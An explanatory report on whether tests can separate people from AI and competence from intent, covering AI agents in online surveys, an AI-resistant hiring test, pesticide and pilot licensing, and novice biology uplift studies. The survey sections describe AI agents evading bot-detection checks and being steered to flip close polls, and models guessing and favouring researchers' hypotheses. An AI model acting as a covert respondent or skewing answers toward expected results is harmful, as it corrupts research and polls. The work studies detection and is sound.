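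He also tried "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for an AI model and nearly impossible for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN or translating into Mandarin. A right answer is meant to reveal an AI. The AI respondent declined 97.7% of these tasks. Its lowest refusal rate was 88%, on a calculus problem. Tests like these are weak because anyone who knows an answer can withhold it.

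The AI respondent was less convincing on state capitals, which sentries in the Ardennes often asked about. It got 75% of them right, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical American.

He had no human comparison group, so his pass rates don't give a likelihood ratio. To save time, he generated most of the answers without entering them into a survey website, though he showed that the system could complete a survey on one. The 99.8% figure therefore measures the quality of the answers rather than the chance of getting through a commercial panel's defences.

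### How few fake answers change a poll

Westwood then calculated how such respondents could have affected seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents who all backed the same candidate would have changed who was ahead. Adding between 55 and 97 would have made the new leader's lead larger than the margin of error.

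A few fake answers are enough because the race was close. A one-point lead among 1,599 people is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other side reverse it. Even 52 fakes would make up only about 3% of the enlarged sample. A gate that keeps outsiders to a few percent of the sample may be good enough for a study of a large effect but useless for polling a tight election.

The AI respondents were easy to steer. Under neutral instructions, 38% of them chose the Republican in the 2028 presidential election. That share rose to 97% when Westwood told them to favour the Republicans and fell to 1% when he told them to favour the Democrats, while their reported party affiliation hardly changed. An attacker would still need accounts on a panel, and the panel would have to select those accounts for the right poll.

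AI answers can distort survey data even when nobody intends harm. Westwood used the model to repeat a well-known experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy. In more than 84% of trials the model guessed what the researchers expected to find, and its answers favoured their hypothesis by about 22 percentage points more than those of the original human participants. Careless people mostly add random noise, which tends to hide an effect, but these answers could make an effect look larger than it is.

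### How many respondents are AI models?

The paper won one of the annual prizes of its journal, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). It also annoyed people who run or study panels. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that he showed an agent completing a survey that someone had handed to it, not one keeping up an account on a panel that checks devices and tracks behaviour over months. They also object that he withheld his code. This is only partly fair, because he published the code that generates the answers and held back the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse. PNAS rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it.

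Andrew Gordon, the Prolific employee, also led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Gordon's team flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as AI agents and at most 1% on every other platform. Most of the flagged respondents behaved like old-fashioned scripted bots, and careless humans did far more damage to the data. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and made the detector. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that Prolific had not let outside researchers examine the detector. The 125 AI surveys came from only five agents, all known to the company, so the trial is weak evidence that the detector would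 catch an agent built to stay hidden.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, supplied the missing human baseline by giving a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person. Five tests were useful, because fewer than 2% of these people failed each one and more than 40% of commercial AI agents did. The five included measures of typing, a multi-part reverse shibboleth and hidden instructions that only software would read. Of the other seven, some flagged almost nobody, human or AI, and more than 16% of the people failed each of the rest. Without the in-person group, a researcher could have mistaken those people for bots.

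The table shows how often people and agents passed every useful test, with the likelihood ratios that follow.

| Who took the survey | Passed every test | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, in person | 97.6% | |
| Commercial agents, simple instructions | 0% | no agent passed |
| Manus agent with a person's help | 3% | 29 |
| ChatGPT Atlas agent with a person's help | 33% | 2.9 |
| Agent whose designer knew the tests | 100% | 0.98 |

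A flaw in the survey's design may have helped Atlas and made its figure too high. The last agent faced only four of the five tests because its designer chose not to tackle reCAPTCHA. Six agents built by designers who had not seen the tests all failed, so secrecy mattered. Secrecy conflicts with the field's expectation that researchers publish their methods, and the team advises colleagues to keep varying their tests.

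The undetected agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 per run, while the survey paid $1. The team concludes that nobody could profit from it, but someone trying to change a poll would not need to profit, and 52 runs would cost about $324.

On the seven platforms the team tested, the share of respondents who failed at least one useful test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. These rates are much higher than Gordon's, probably in part because they include people who looked up or pasted answers. Mechanical Turk did worst by a wide margin in both studies. The team also found that Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as far more ethical than the in-person group did, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once the team removed everyone who had failed a test.

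The cost of running AI agents is already falling. In January and February 2026, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues ran nine agents 40 times each through a survey that 3,242 Americans had also taken (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026). Three of the agents ran free models on the researchers' own computer, so they cost only the electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Free-text answers were the best way to tell agents from people.

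That last finding compares the average answer of each agent with the average human answer, but a pollster has to judge one respondent at a time. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested existing detectors of AI-written text on individual responses. The detectors easily caught naive use of AI, but their accuracy fell towards chance when an agent imitated a whole respondent. Combining several behavioural clues helped.

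Real people who use a chatbot to answer are harder to classify. Westwood cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI on open-ended questions in 2024. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), by another team that included Rilla, reports a pilot on the same platform in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something during one open-ended question. A check for whether participants are human should admit all of them, even though their answers may not be their own.

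Westwood warns that harder questions would bias the sample in a new way, by shutting out people with less education and people who speak English as a second language. He recommends that panels disclose how they verify members and that researchers go back to recruiting by postal address when accuracy matters most. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) suggest a cheaper compromise, which is to run a preliminary study and invite back only the participants who gave good data.

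### Anthropic's test for engineers

Employers face the same problem when candidates take a test at home. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), Hume describes what happened to a test he wrote for Anthropic, where he leads a team that makes programs run faster on the specialised chips used to train AI models. Candidates had four hours to speed up a slow program for a simulated chip, and were scored by how many clock cycles their version needed. They could use AI tools, as they would at work.

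The test separated people well at first. One early candidate scored far above the rest, and soon after joining he found a way around a fault that was blocking the launch of a model. Some of the team's best engineers came straight from university with little on their CVs and were hired because of their scores. About 1,000 people took the test over a year and a half, and Anthropic hired dozens of them. Hume gives no figures for how well scores predicted later performance, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done.

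By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the time limit. Hume responded by starting the second version at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and cutting the limit to two hours. That worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and, after two hours, matched the best score any person had achieved in that time. The person with that score had relied heavily on Claude 4, so a top engineer using the older model did about as well as the newer model working alone.

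Anyone could now get a top score by giving the test to Claude, so a high score was no longer evidence of skill. Colleagues suggested banning AI, but Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted candidates to work as they would on the job. He also rejected a suggestion to require candidates to beat Claude by a clear margin, because people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and their best strategy might be to let Claude do the work and watch.

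He tried a new problem based on one of the harder optimisations he had done at work. Opus 4.5 solved it when he gave it more time to think, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems. So he turned to puzzles in a tiny programming language unlike anything engineers normally use. Opus 4.5 did badly on them, and early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, but the puzzles look much less like the job.

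With unlimited time, people still did better on the original task. Anthropic published it as an open challenge with Claude's results (fewer cycles are better):

| Solution | Clock cycles |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session (about equal to the best person in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours with more computing power | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
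| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours with improved software | 1,363 |

Hume wrote in January that the fastest human solution was substantially better than any of these. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

### Questions that favour people or chatbots

Hume found his replacement questions by trial and error. Exam boards look for biased questions more systematically, using a method called differential item functioning. They compare people of the same overall ability from two groups, such as native and second-language speakers. If one group does worse on a maths question, its wording may be testing English as well as maths.

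Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), treated chatbots as one of the groups. For each question they fitted the equation

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

Here R is the test-taker's score on all the other questions, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ is well above zero, the question is easier for a chatbot than for an equally able person, and if it is well below zero, the question is harder for the chatbot. If β₃ differs from zero, the gap changes with ability.

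The team used a chemistry test of 22 questions that 931 high school students had taken, and the 40 quantitative questions of a university entrance exam that more than 4,800 people had taken. An older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took both tests 20 times. To measure the method's false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of people and ran it again 50 times. The method flagged nothing on the entrance exam and was mostly stable on the chemistry test, except on a few questions that correlated poorly with the rest. A simpler and more common version of the method raised many more false alarms.

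The method flagged ten questions on each test, some favouring chatbots and some favouring people. Two chemistry experts then looked at what the flagged chemistry questions required. The table shows four of those questions, with averages before matching for ability.

| What the question required | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpreting a diagram of a solution | 92% | 48% | 1.9 |
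| Noticing what the wording implied about gas volumes | 78% | 37% | 2.1 |
| Applying conservation of mass to a whole experiment | 48% | 98% | 0.49 |
| Working out which substance gains electrons | 37% | 80% | 0.47 |

The chatbots avoided traps that catch students with common misconceptions, but did worse when they had to read pictures, notice subtle wording or complete a long calculation without error.

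These strengths and weaknesses are unlikely to last. The chatbots' scores fell into two clusters, with the newer models well ahead, so the average understates what the newer ones can do, though Zeinfeld and colleagues caution that those models may have seen some questions in training. CAPTCHAs also relied on people being better than programs at reading pictures, until programs caught up. A question that works because models are bad at something can stop working with the next release, as Hume found twice. Questions that chatbots answer suspiciously well may work for longer, but only against someone who copies every answer without thinking. Westwood expects clever trick questions to stop working quickly, and the record so far supports him.

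### Testing people with their AI tools

Some of this trouble disappears if the tester allows AI and measures what a person achieves with it. An engineer who will work with Claude every day should arguably take the test with Claude, and an employer who permits it has no ban to enforce. Hume held this view from the start and through every redesign.

Allowing AI in a test separates candidates only while the person changes the result. When Opus 4.5 alone matched the best engineer, the score measured the model, and allowing AI could not restore the difference between candidates. Whether people add anything depends on the task. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied teams checking whether published social science results could be reproduced. People working with AI did better than teams led by AI, so the people contributed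 something. But they did no better than people working without AI, so a score earned with AI on that task would not have shown any benefit from using it.

Allowing AI also does little for opinion polls. A pollster wants to know what the respondent thinks, so a chatbot's opinion is no use, even if the respondent admits using one.

For engineers, the harder problem is finding an afternoon-length task in which the person still matters. Hume says his colleagues now spend their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they work correctly and simplifying code Claude has written. He finds these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background.

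## Licence exams for pilots and pesticide users

Agencies that license pesticide users and pilots want to know whether applicants are competent, as do employers who test engineers. Knowledge tests suit this purpose better than the purposes described so far. Memorising Watergate trivia does not make a child an adult, nor does memorising someone's old addresses turn a thief into that person. But a person who studies how to handle a poison safely, and remembers it, has acquired much of what the examiner was looking for.

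### Certifying pesticide users

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restricts a pesticide if it would be too dangerous in general use but acceptable in competent hands. The general public cannot buy restricted products. There were about 900 of them, or 5% of all registered pesticides, when the EPA revised its standards in *Pesticides; Certification of Pesticide Applicators* (2017). According to the EPA's *Certification Standards for Pesticide Applicators*, about a million people hold certificates to use them, and an estimated 930,000 more work under a certificate holder's supervision.

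States, territories and some tribes run the pesticide exams and issue the certificates, while the EPA sets minimum standards and approves their plans. Commercial applicators, who mostly spray for hire, must pass at least two written exams. One covers the core knowledge every user needs, such as how to read a label, how people get poisoned, first aid, the effects of weather and drainage, how to calibrate equipment, and the law. The other covers the candidate's line of work, such as crops, forests or public health.

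Congress has barred the EPA from requiring farmers who treat their own land to take an exam, so they can qualify through a training course unless their state requires an exam. Pennsylvania's exam has 75 multiple-choice questions and a three-hour limit, according to Penn State Extension's *How to Become a Private Certified Pesticide Applicator*.

The federal standards also guard against cheating. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Requirements for Applicators of Restricted Use Pesticides* (2017), a proctor must watch commercial candidates throughout the exam. Candidates must prove their identity, may speak only to the proctor, and may use only the reference materials the proctor hands out.

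Many states used to be much laxer. CTAG's *Positive Identification Requirement for Pesticide Applicator Certification Exams* (2006), by a working group of government officials and university trainers, reports a 2002 survey of state agencies. Of the 50 that answered about each type of candidate, 33 did not ask farmers for identification and 21 did not ask commercial candidates. The working group knew of cases in Washington and North Dakota in which someone had taken the exam for another person. Minnesota will not abolish its mail-in exam for farmers until 2027, according to the University of Minnesota Extension.

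A person without a certificate may use many restricted products under supervision, and the supervisor need not be at the site unless the label requires it. The 2017 revision added safety training for these workers and a way for them to reach the supervisor immediately. It also limited certificates to five years, though holders can renew through training alone. In 2026 North Carolina told certificate holders to watch a one-hour video on the new standards or retake their exams, according to N.C. Cooperative Extension's *New Mandatory NCDA&CS Pesticide Certification and Training Standards*.

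The revision also stopped people who could not read from qualifying through an oral exam for a single product. This shuts some people out completely, much as a picture CAPTCHA shuts out blind visitors. But blind visitors are human and should pass a CAPTCHA, whereas a pesticide user who cannot read the label lacks part of the competence the exam is meant to measure.

### Evidence on accidents

The EPA expected the revised standards to prevent 54% to 68% of the accidental illnesses that restricted pesticides cause. It based this range on reports of workplace poisonings from 2008 to 2011. Staff judged 196 of the 366 relevant cases preventable, because the user had made an error that the new provisions addressed, and another 51 possibly preventable.

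That forecast assumes that the provisions work when people follow them. It also covers the whole package, including supervision and a minimum age, so it does not isolate the effect of the exam. All the poisonings happened while the older certification system was in force. The EPA valued the illnesses it expected to prevent at $13.2 million to $24.3 million a year, less than the rule's annual cost of $31.3 million. It justified the rule partly by benefits it could not put a dollar value on, such as less chronic illness.

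Studies of training elsewhere give some support to the idea that knowledge makes people safer. *Farmers' Training on Pesticide Use Is Associated with Elevated Safety Behavior* (Damalas and Koutroubas, 2017) compared 82 trained and untrained farmers and found that the trained ones generally reported safer habits. This may be because careful farmers are more likely to attend a course, so randomised trials are more informative.

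*Educational Intervention Effects on Pesticide-Related Knowledge, Attitudes, Practices, Exposure, and Health* (Ssekkadde, Tomberge and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 539 Ugandan smallholders. One group took a two-day safety course, a second took the course and then received 20 text messages, and a third got neither. A year later, the course had raised knowledge scores by 4.4 percentage points, or 6.1 with the messages. Scores for everyday practice did not change significantly in either trained group.

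A separate measure of exposure during spraying fell slightly, by 1.2 and 1.6 points, because farmers reported wearing more protective equipment. Only the group that also received messages reported fewer symptoms of poisoning. Farmers who know more are therefore not always much safer, at least after a short course. The Ugandan farmers took no licensing exam and had no licence at stake, so the results may understate the effect of certification in the United States.

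### What the hijackers had passed

The four hijackers who flew the airliners on 11 September 2001 all held US pilot certificates. The 9/11 Commission (2004) traced their training and that of two other hijackers who had tried to become pilots.

| Hijacker | What he passed | Concerns his instructors raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mohamed Atta and Marwan al Shehhi | Private pilot test (August 2000), instrument certificate (November), commercial pilot test (December) | Rude and aggressive, and sometimes fought the instructor for the controls |
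| Ziad Jarrah | Private pilot certificate for single-engine planes (August 2000) | Unfit to fly alone on a busy low-altitude route past New York |
| Hani Hanjour | Private pilot's licence, then a commercial certificate (April 1999) | Poor English, simulator work well below standard, poor piloting |
| Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar | Nothing | Too little English, no interest in takeoffs or landings |

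Atta and Shehhi failed an early exam for the instrument rating, which qualifies a pilot to fly by instruments alone, and told the school they were in a hurry because jobs were waiting for them at home. They returned to their previous school and earned their instrument certificates within weeks.

Hanjour was the weakest of the four. One instructor advised him to give up training on multi-engine planes because of his poor English. Another discouraged him from continuing on a Boeing 737 simulator, but he finished the course. That summer a New Jersey instructor refused to take him along the Hudson a second time because he flew so badly.

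Nearly all of these concerns were about skill, language or manners, as one would expect from instructors whose job was to produce safe pilots. Some instructors noticed nothing unusual. In AIN's *Hijack pilots showed average skills, say their instructors* (2007), an instructor who had trained Atta and Shehhi after they earned their commercial certificates called them average for their experience and "respectful and quiet almost to the point of being shy".

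The tests correctly showed that the men could fly small planes to the required standard. A stricter standard might have stopped Hanjour, but only because he was a poor pilot.

### Competence and intent

An exam reduces harm from ignorance, but preventing deliberate harm requires a different kind of evidence. An exam can be good at detecting ignorance and useless at detecting malice, because its results have a separate likelihood ratio for each trait.

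Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a pesticide certificate, of whom 700 know the job and 300 do not. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second pass, the likelihood ratio for competence is 4.5, and the exam cuts the share of unqualified people from 30% of applicants to about 9% of those who pass. Now suppose that one of the 1,000 wants to poison somebody and has studied enough to have a 90% chance of passing. The honest applicants pass 69% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for good faith is about 0.77, and a person who passes is very slightly more likely to be the poisoner than an applicant chosen at random.

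Lessons make a careless pilot less dangerous, but they can make someone who intends harm more capable, as they did with Atta. Checks on someone like him are most useful before the first lesson, and they should look at his associates and past conduct. The difference between carelessness and ill intent matters just as much when an AI company decides whom to help with hazardous science.

### Vetting before flight training

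After the attacks, Congress barred flight schools from training anyone who is not a US citizen or national until the government has checked whether that person is a security threat. The official summary reproduced in Justia's *Transportation Security Administration May 1, 2024* (2024) traces the requirement to two aviation security laws. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has run these checks since 2004, at first under an interim rule that it made final in 2024.

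The check, called a security threat assessment, must generally come before training. It covers students of freelance instructors as well as those at large schools. TSA (2024) exempts foreign military pilots endorsed by the US Department of Defense. An approval lasts five years and the application fee is $140, according to *TSA finalizes Flight Training Security Program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

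Flight schools must now also check whether each trainee is a citizen, train their staff in security awareness and name a security coordinator to deal with the TSA, according to the AOPA. These duties apply even to schools that teach only Americans. In 2000 Hazmi and Mihdhar told a pilot in San Diego that they wanted to start on Boeing jets straight away, and he concluded that they were joking or dreaming. An instructor with security training might now report such a request, though most people who make one presumably mean no harm.

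The assessment applies only to foreigners. Today's rule would have covered the four hijackers who flew the planes on 11 September, all of them foreigners, but an American with the same plans would only have to prove citizenship.

### Explosives licensing

In the United States, federal workplace safety rules require blasters on construction sites to show that they can handle explosives safely, and many states set licensing exams. These requirements test competence, while a background check screens for the risk of misuse.

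Congress extended that check in the Safe Explosives Act of 2002. Since May 2003, everyone who receives explosives has needed a federal licence or permit, according to *Implementation of the Safe Explosives Act* (2003), from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The people in charge of a business must submit fingerprints and photographs, and the business must identify every employee who will have access to explosives. ATF checks these people and issues letters of clearance to those the law does not bar. It also inspects businesses, generally at least once every three years.

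The law barred three more groups. ATF's *Safe Explosives Act FAQs* (2003) lists them as most foreigners, people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and Americans who have renounced their citizenship. Officials can check whether someone belongs to one of these groups, but membership doesn't show that the person plans to hurt anyone. Most people in the three groups would presumably never misuse explosives, so the law bars many harmless people by design. Someone outside these groups who has never come to official attention will pass, even if they plan to hurt someone.

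### Do exams deter people with bad intentions?

An exam might still keep out some ill-meaning people, because it takes effort and brings them into contact with strangers. Flight training did stop two determined terrorists, Hazmi and Mihdhar, from becoming pilots. They gave up their lessons by the end of May 2000, mainly because they could not learn English. But both took part in the attack as members of Hanjour's team, and when al Qaeda needed another pilot, it found Hanjour, who already had his commercial certificate. Money was not much of an obstacle either, since the plotters wired Atta and Shehhi $114,500 in less than three months.

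A lone person acting on impulse has no one to sponsor them or take their place. Pennsylvania takes about a month to return exam results, which may be long enough for some people to calm down, and candidates have to give a name that the police could later trace. CTAG thought that checking identification would provide "minimal deterrence" to people who wanted to use pesticides for assault or murder. That seems a fair guess, but the group gave no count of people deterred, and anyone who gives up before applying leaves no record.

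Months of lessons also give instructors a chance to notice things no exam would reveal, but most of the hijackers' instructors saw ordinary or irritating students. Those who had doubts attributed them to the students' lack of talent.

### How often background checks go wrong

Background checks had a mixed record against the same plot. Ramzi Binalshibh, who was supposed to train alongside Jarrah, applied repeatedly for an American visa in 2000 and never got one. Officials doubted that his ties abroad were strong enough to make him leave the United States. They were looking for people who might overstay, and stopped a terrorist by luck. He went on to coordinate the plot from outside the country. The plot's four pilots got through immigration and customs inspections 17 times between May 2000 and August 2001, according to a 9/11 Commission staff study.

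Sometimes the check never happens. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General compared ATF's files on explosives workers with the FBI's and found that 59 of 683 employees, or 9%, had never had the required check. ATF had still cleared 25 of them. The share of dangerous people who pass could be higher or lower than 9%, because most of the unchecked employees were presumably harmless and a completed check can also miss someone.

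Delays and wrongful exclusions harm people who need clearance to work. The IME, the explosives makers' trade association, complains that checks can take up to six months. It wants a quicker appeal for long-serving employees whom ATF flags when their employer renews its licence. ATF may have flagged some of them by mistake, while others may have acquired a disqualifying record since the last check.

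Federal standards require pesticide users to prove their identity but not to pass a background check. Even an accurate check would flag many innocent people. If ten of the million certificate holders meant to poison someone, and a check caught half of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, it would stop five would-be poisoners and about 10,000 innocent people, most of them trying to earn a living. An appeals process could clear many of the innocent people, but officials would have to avoid clearing the five would-be poisoners as well.

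## Novices with chatbots on expert biology tests

A proctored exam can measure competence because candidates have to answer for themselves. An applicant at home can use an AI model, and researchers have now measured how well beginners with that help do on tests written for trained biologists. The results matter to anyone who treats expert knowledge as a sign of training, including an AI company considering quizzing its users.

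### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test is a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models with one another and with people. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, usually with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, explains in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* how it tried to capture know-how that virologists pick up from colleagues rather than textbooks. The questions cover standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a little material it judged too hazardous.

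Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own experiments. All had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. People without that training then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio dropped every question they got right, which left 322. This protected the test only against answers found through a search engine.

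SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to the specialties they had named, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had been given. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already outscored the median virologist in February 2024.

The virologists' average is low partly because of the scoring. In the format used for the comparison, each question lists four to ten statements, and a person gets credit only for selecting exactly the true ones. Someone with an independent 75% chance of judging each of five statements correctly would get credit on only 24% of questions, compared with 3% for someone guessing by coin toss.

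The answer key also records the consensus of a few virologists, so test-takers score higher when they agree with the profession's usual view. SecureBio suspects that models do well because their training data contain the views of a whole field, whereas each expert knows only part of it. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it is not certain the key is always right. Using a test like this to control access would exclude most trained virologists, even if no beginner had any help.

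### Fifty-seven novices and eight tests

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI models help people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Most of the team came from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models.

Ten of the 57 participants came from mostly non-scientific backgrounds such as English, film and communications. Over two months they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. Each typically did one long task, with or without AI models.

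Participants in the control condition could search the web but had to avoid all AI, including the AI summaries in Google's results. Those in the other condition could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. The table lists the participants' tasks.

| Test | Subject | Time limit per task | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
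| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 1.5 hours | 60 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| LAB-Bench | Research literature, figures and protocols | 1.5 hours | 28 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 4 hours | 18 |
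| World Class Biology | Research problems with several parts | 6 hours | 20 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Programming, partly with simulated lab equipment | 5 hours | 3 |
| Long-Form Virology | One problem in six parts | 13 hours | 1 |

Novices with chatbots did better than controls on seven of the eight tests. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than tripling. The study's headline figure of "4.16 times as accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies.

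On the Virology Capabilities Test, controls got 5.1% of questions right and novices with models got 27.7%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, controls got 10.4% and novices with models got 41.3%. The biggest gain was on a programming task, where controls averaged 17% and novices with models averaged 78%. On another programming task, both groups scored zero.

Long-Form Virology was the exception, with controls averaging 58% and novices with models 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone had received the research paper the problem was based on, so the controls did not have to do the hardest part of the search. The participants' instructions also left out a section that the grading rubric covered.

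Experts had taken four of the tests, and novices using models outscored them on three. For the three tests that focus on laboratory practice, the table compares experts, novices using models, and the best or average model working alone. The likelihood ratios treat each question as a separate gate for admitting experts.

| Test | Experts without AI | Novices with models | Models alone | Likelihood ratio, experts to novices with models | Likelihood ratio, experts to models alone |
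| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.2% | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3, in SecureBio's tests) | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.5% | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | 1.3 | 0.66 |

Against novices who had only the internet, the ratio was 4.4 on the first test and 3.0 on the second. Those ratios are respectable for a knowledge test, but AI models eliminated that separation. As with CAPTCHA, adding questions would not restore it.

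Models alone usually did better than novices using them. This seems to be partly because the novices did not simply copy the models' answers. About 83% tried to check the models' output, and half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so on this kind of test a beginner who copies a model's answer may outscore one who thinks it through.

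On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, novices with chatbots scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think the back-and-forth between person and model helps on open-ended questions. But a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, so the team stopped collecting data early, and the result rests on 18 questions.

Participants were poor judges of when they were right. Novices with models were correct about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident, compared with about 35% for controls. The models' safeguards rarely hindered the novices who used them.

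### How fair the comparison with experts was

Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half. The experts could look things up but could not use AI models or ask colleagues, though virologists usually solve this kind of problem by asking colleagues. These rules probably explain some of the novices' advantage over the experts, but they matter less for the comparison between novices with and without models, who had the same amount of time.

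No group of experts used the models. At a real gate, trained biologists would have the same chatbots as novices, and if both groups copied from the same model, they would pass equally often. Experts might do better by spotting the model's mistakes, but Hume's test for engineers gives some reason to doubt this, because the best person using an older model did no better than the newer model alone.

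The sample for the knowledge tests was also small, at ten people. If each condition covered every question once, controls got about three of the 60 virology questions right and novices with models about 17. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but another ten people might have scored quite differently.

If anything, the novices' scores were probably too low, because most of those who took the written tests were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Someone who wanted to pass an access gate would presumably try harder and learn which model to trust.

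Unlike multiple-choice answers, written answers give examiners another clue that someone used a model. Answers from novices with models were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists, probably because some of the text came straight from a model.

### The same question in a laboratory

All of that work was done on a computer. In a post for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, someone who worked on a later trial asked whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

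For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, half studied a biological science, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

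The participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After safety training and a short course in using AI models, they worked on their own. Five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring liquids accurately, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing virus particles and measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

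The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. The models came closest to helping with cell culture, where 69% of the group with models succeeded and 55% of the group without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture gap was wider (80% to 63%) and statistically significant.

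Only nine people finished the trial, so its null result is weak evidence against modest effects. The team had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the group with models to finish. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results beforehand. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts for the two groups were 12% and 27%. With so few finishers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

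The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. AI probably helped these beginners somewhat, but much less than it helped the novices who worked on screen.

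A smaller study points in the same direction. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab to make bacteria produce a harmless protein over three days. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

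| Study and measure | With AI models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues, three central tasks | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 2 or 3 of 5 |

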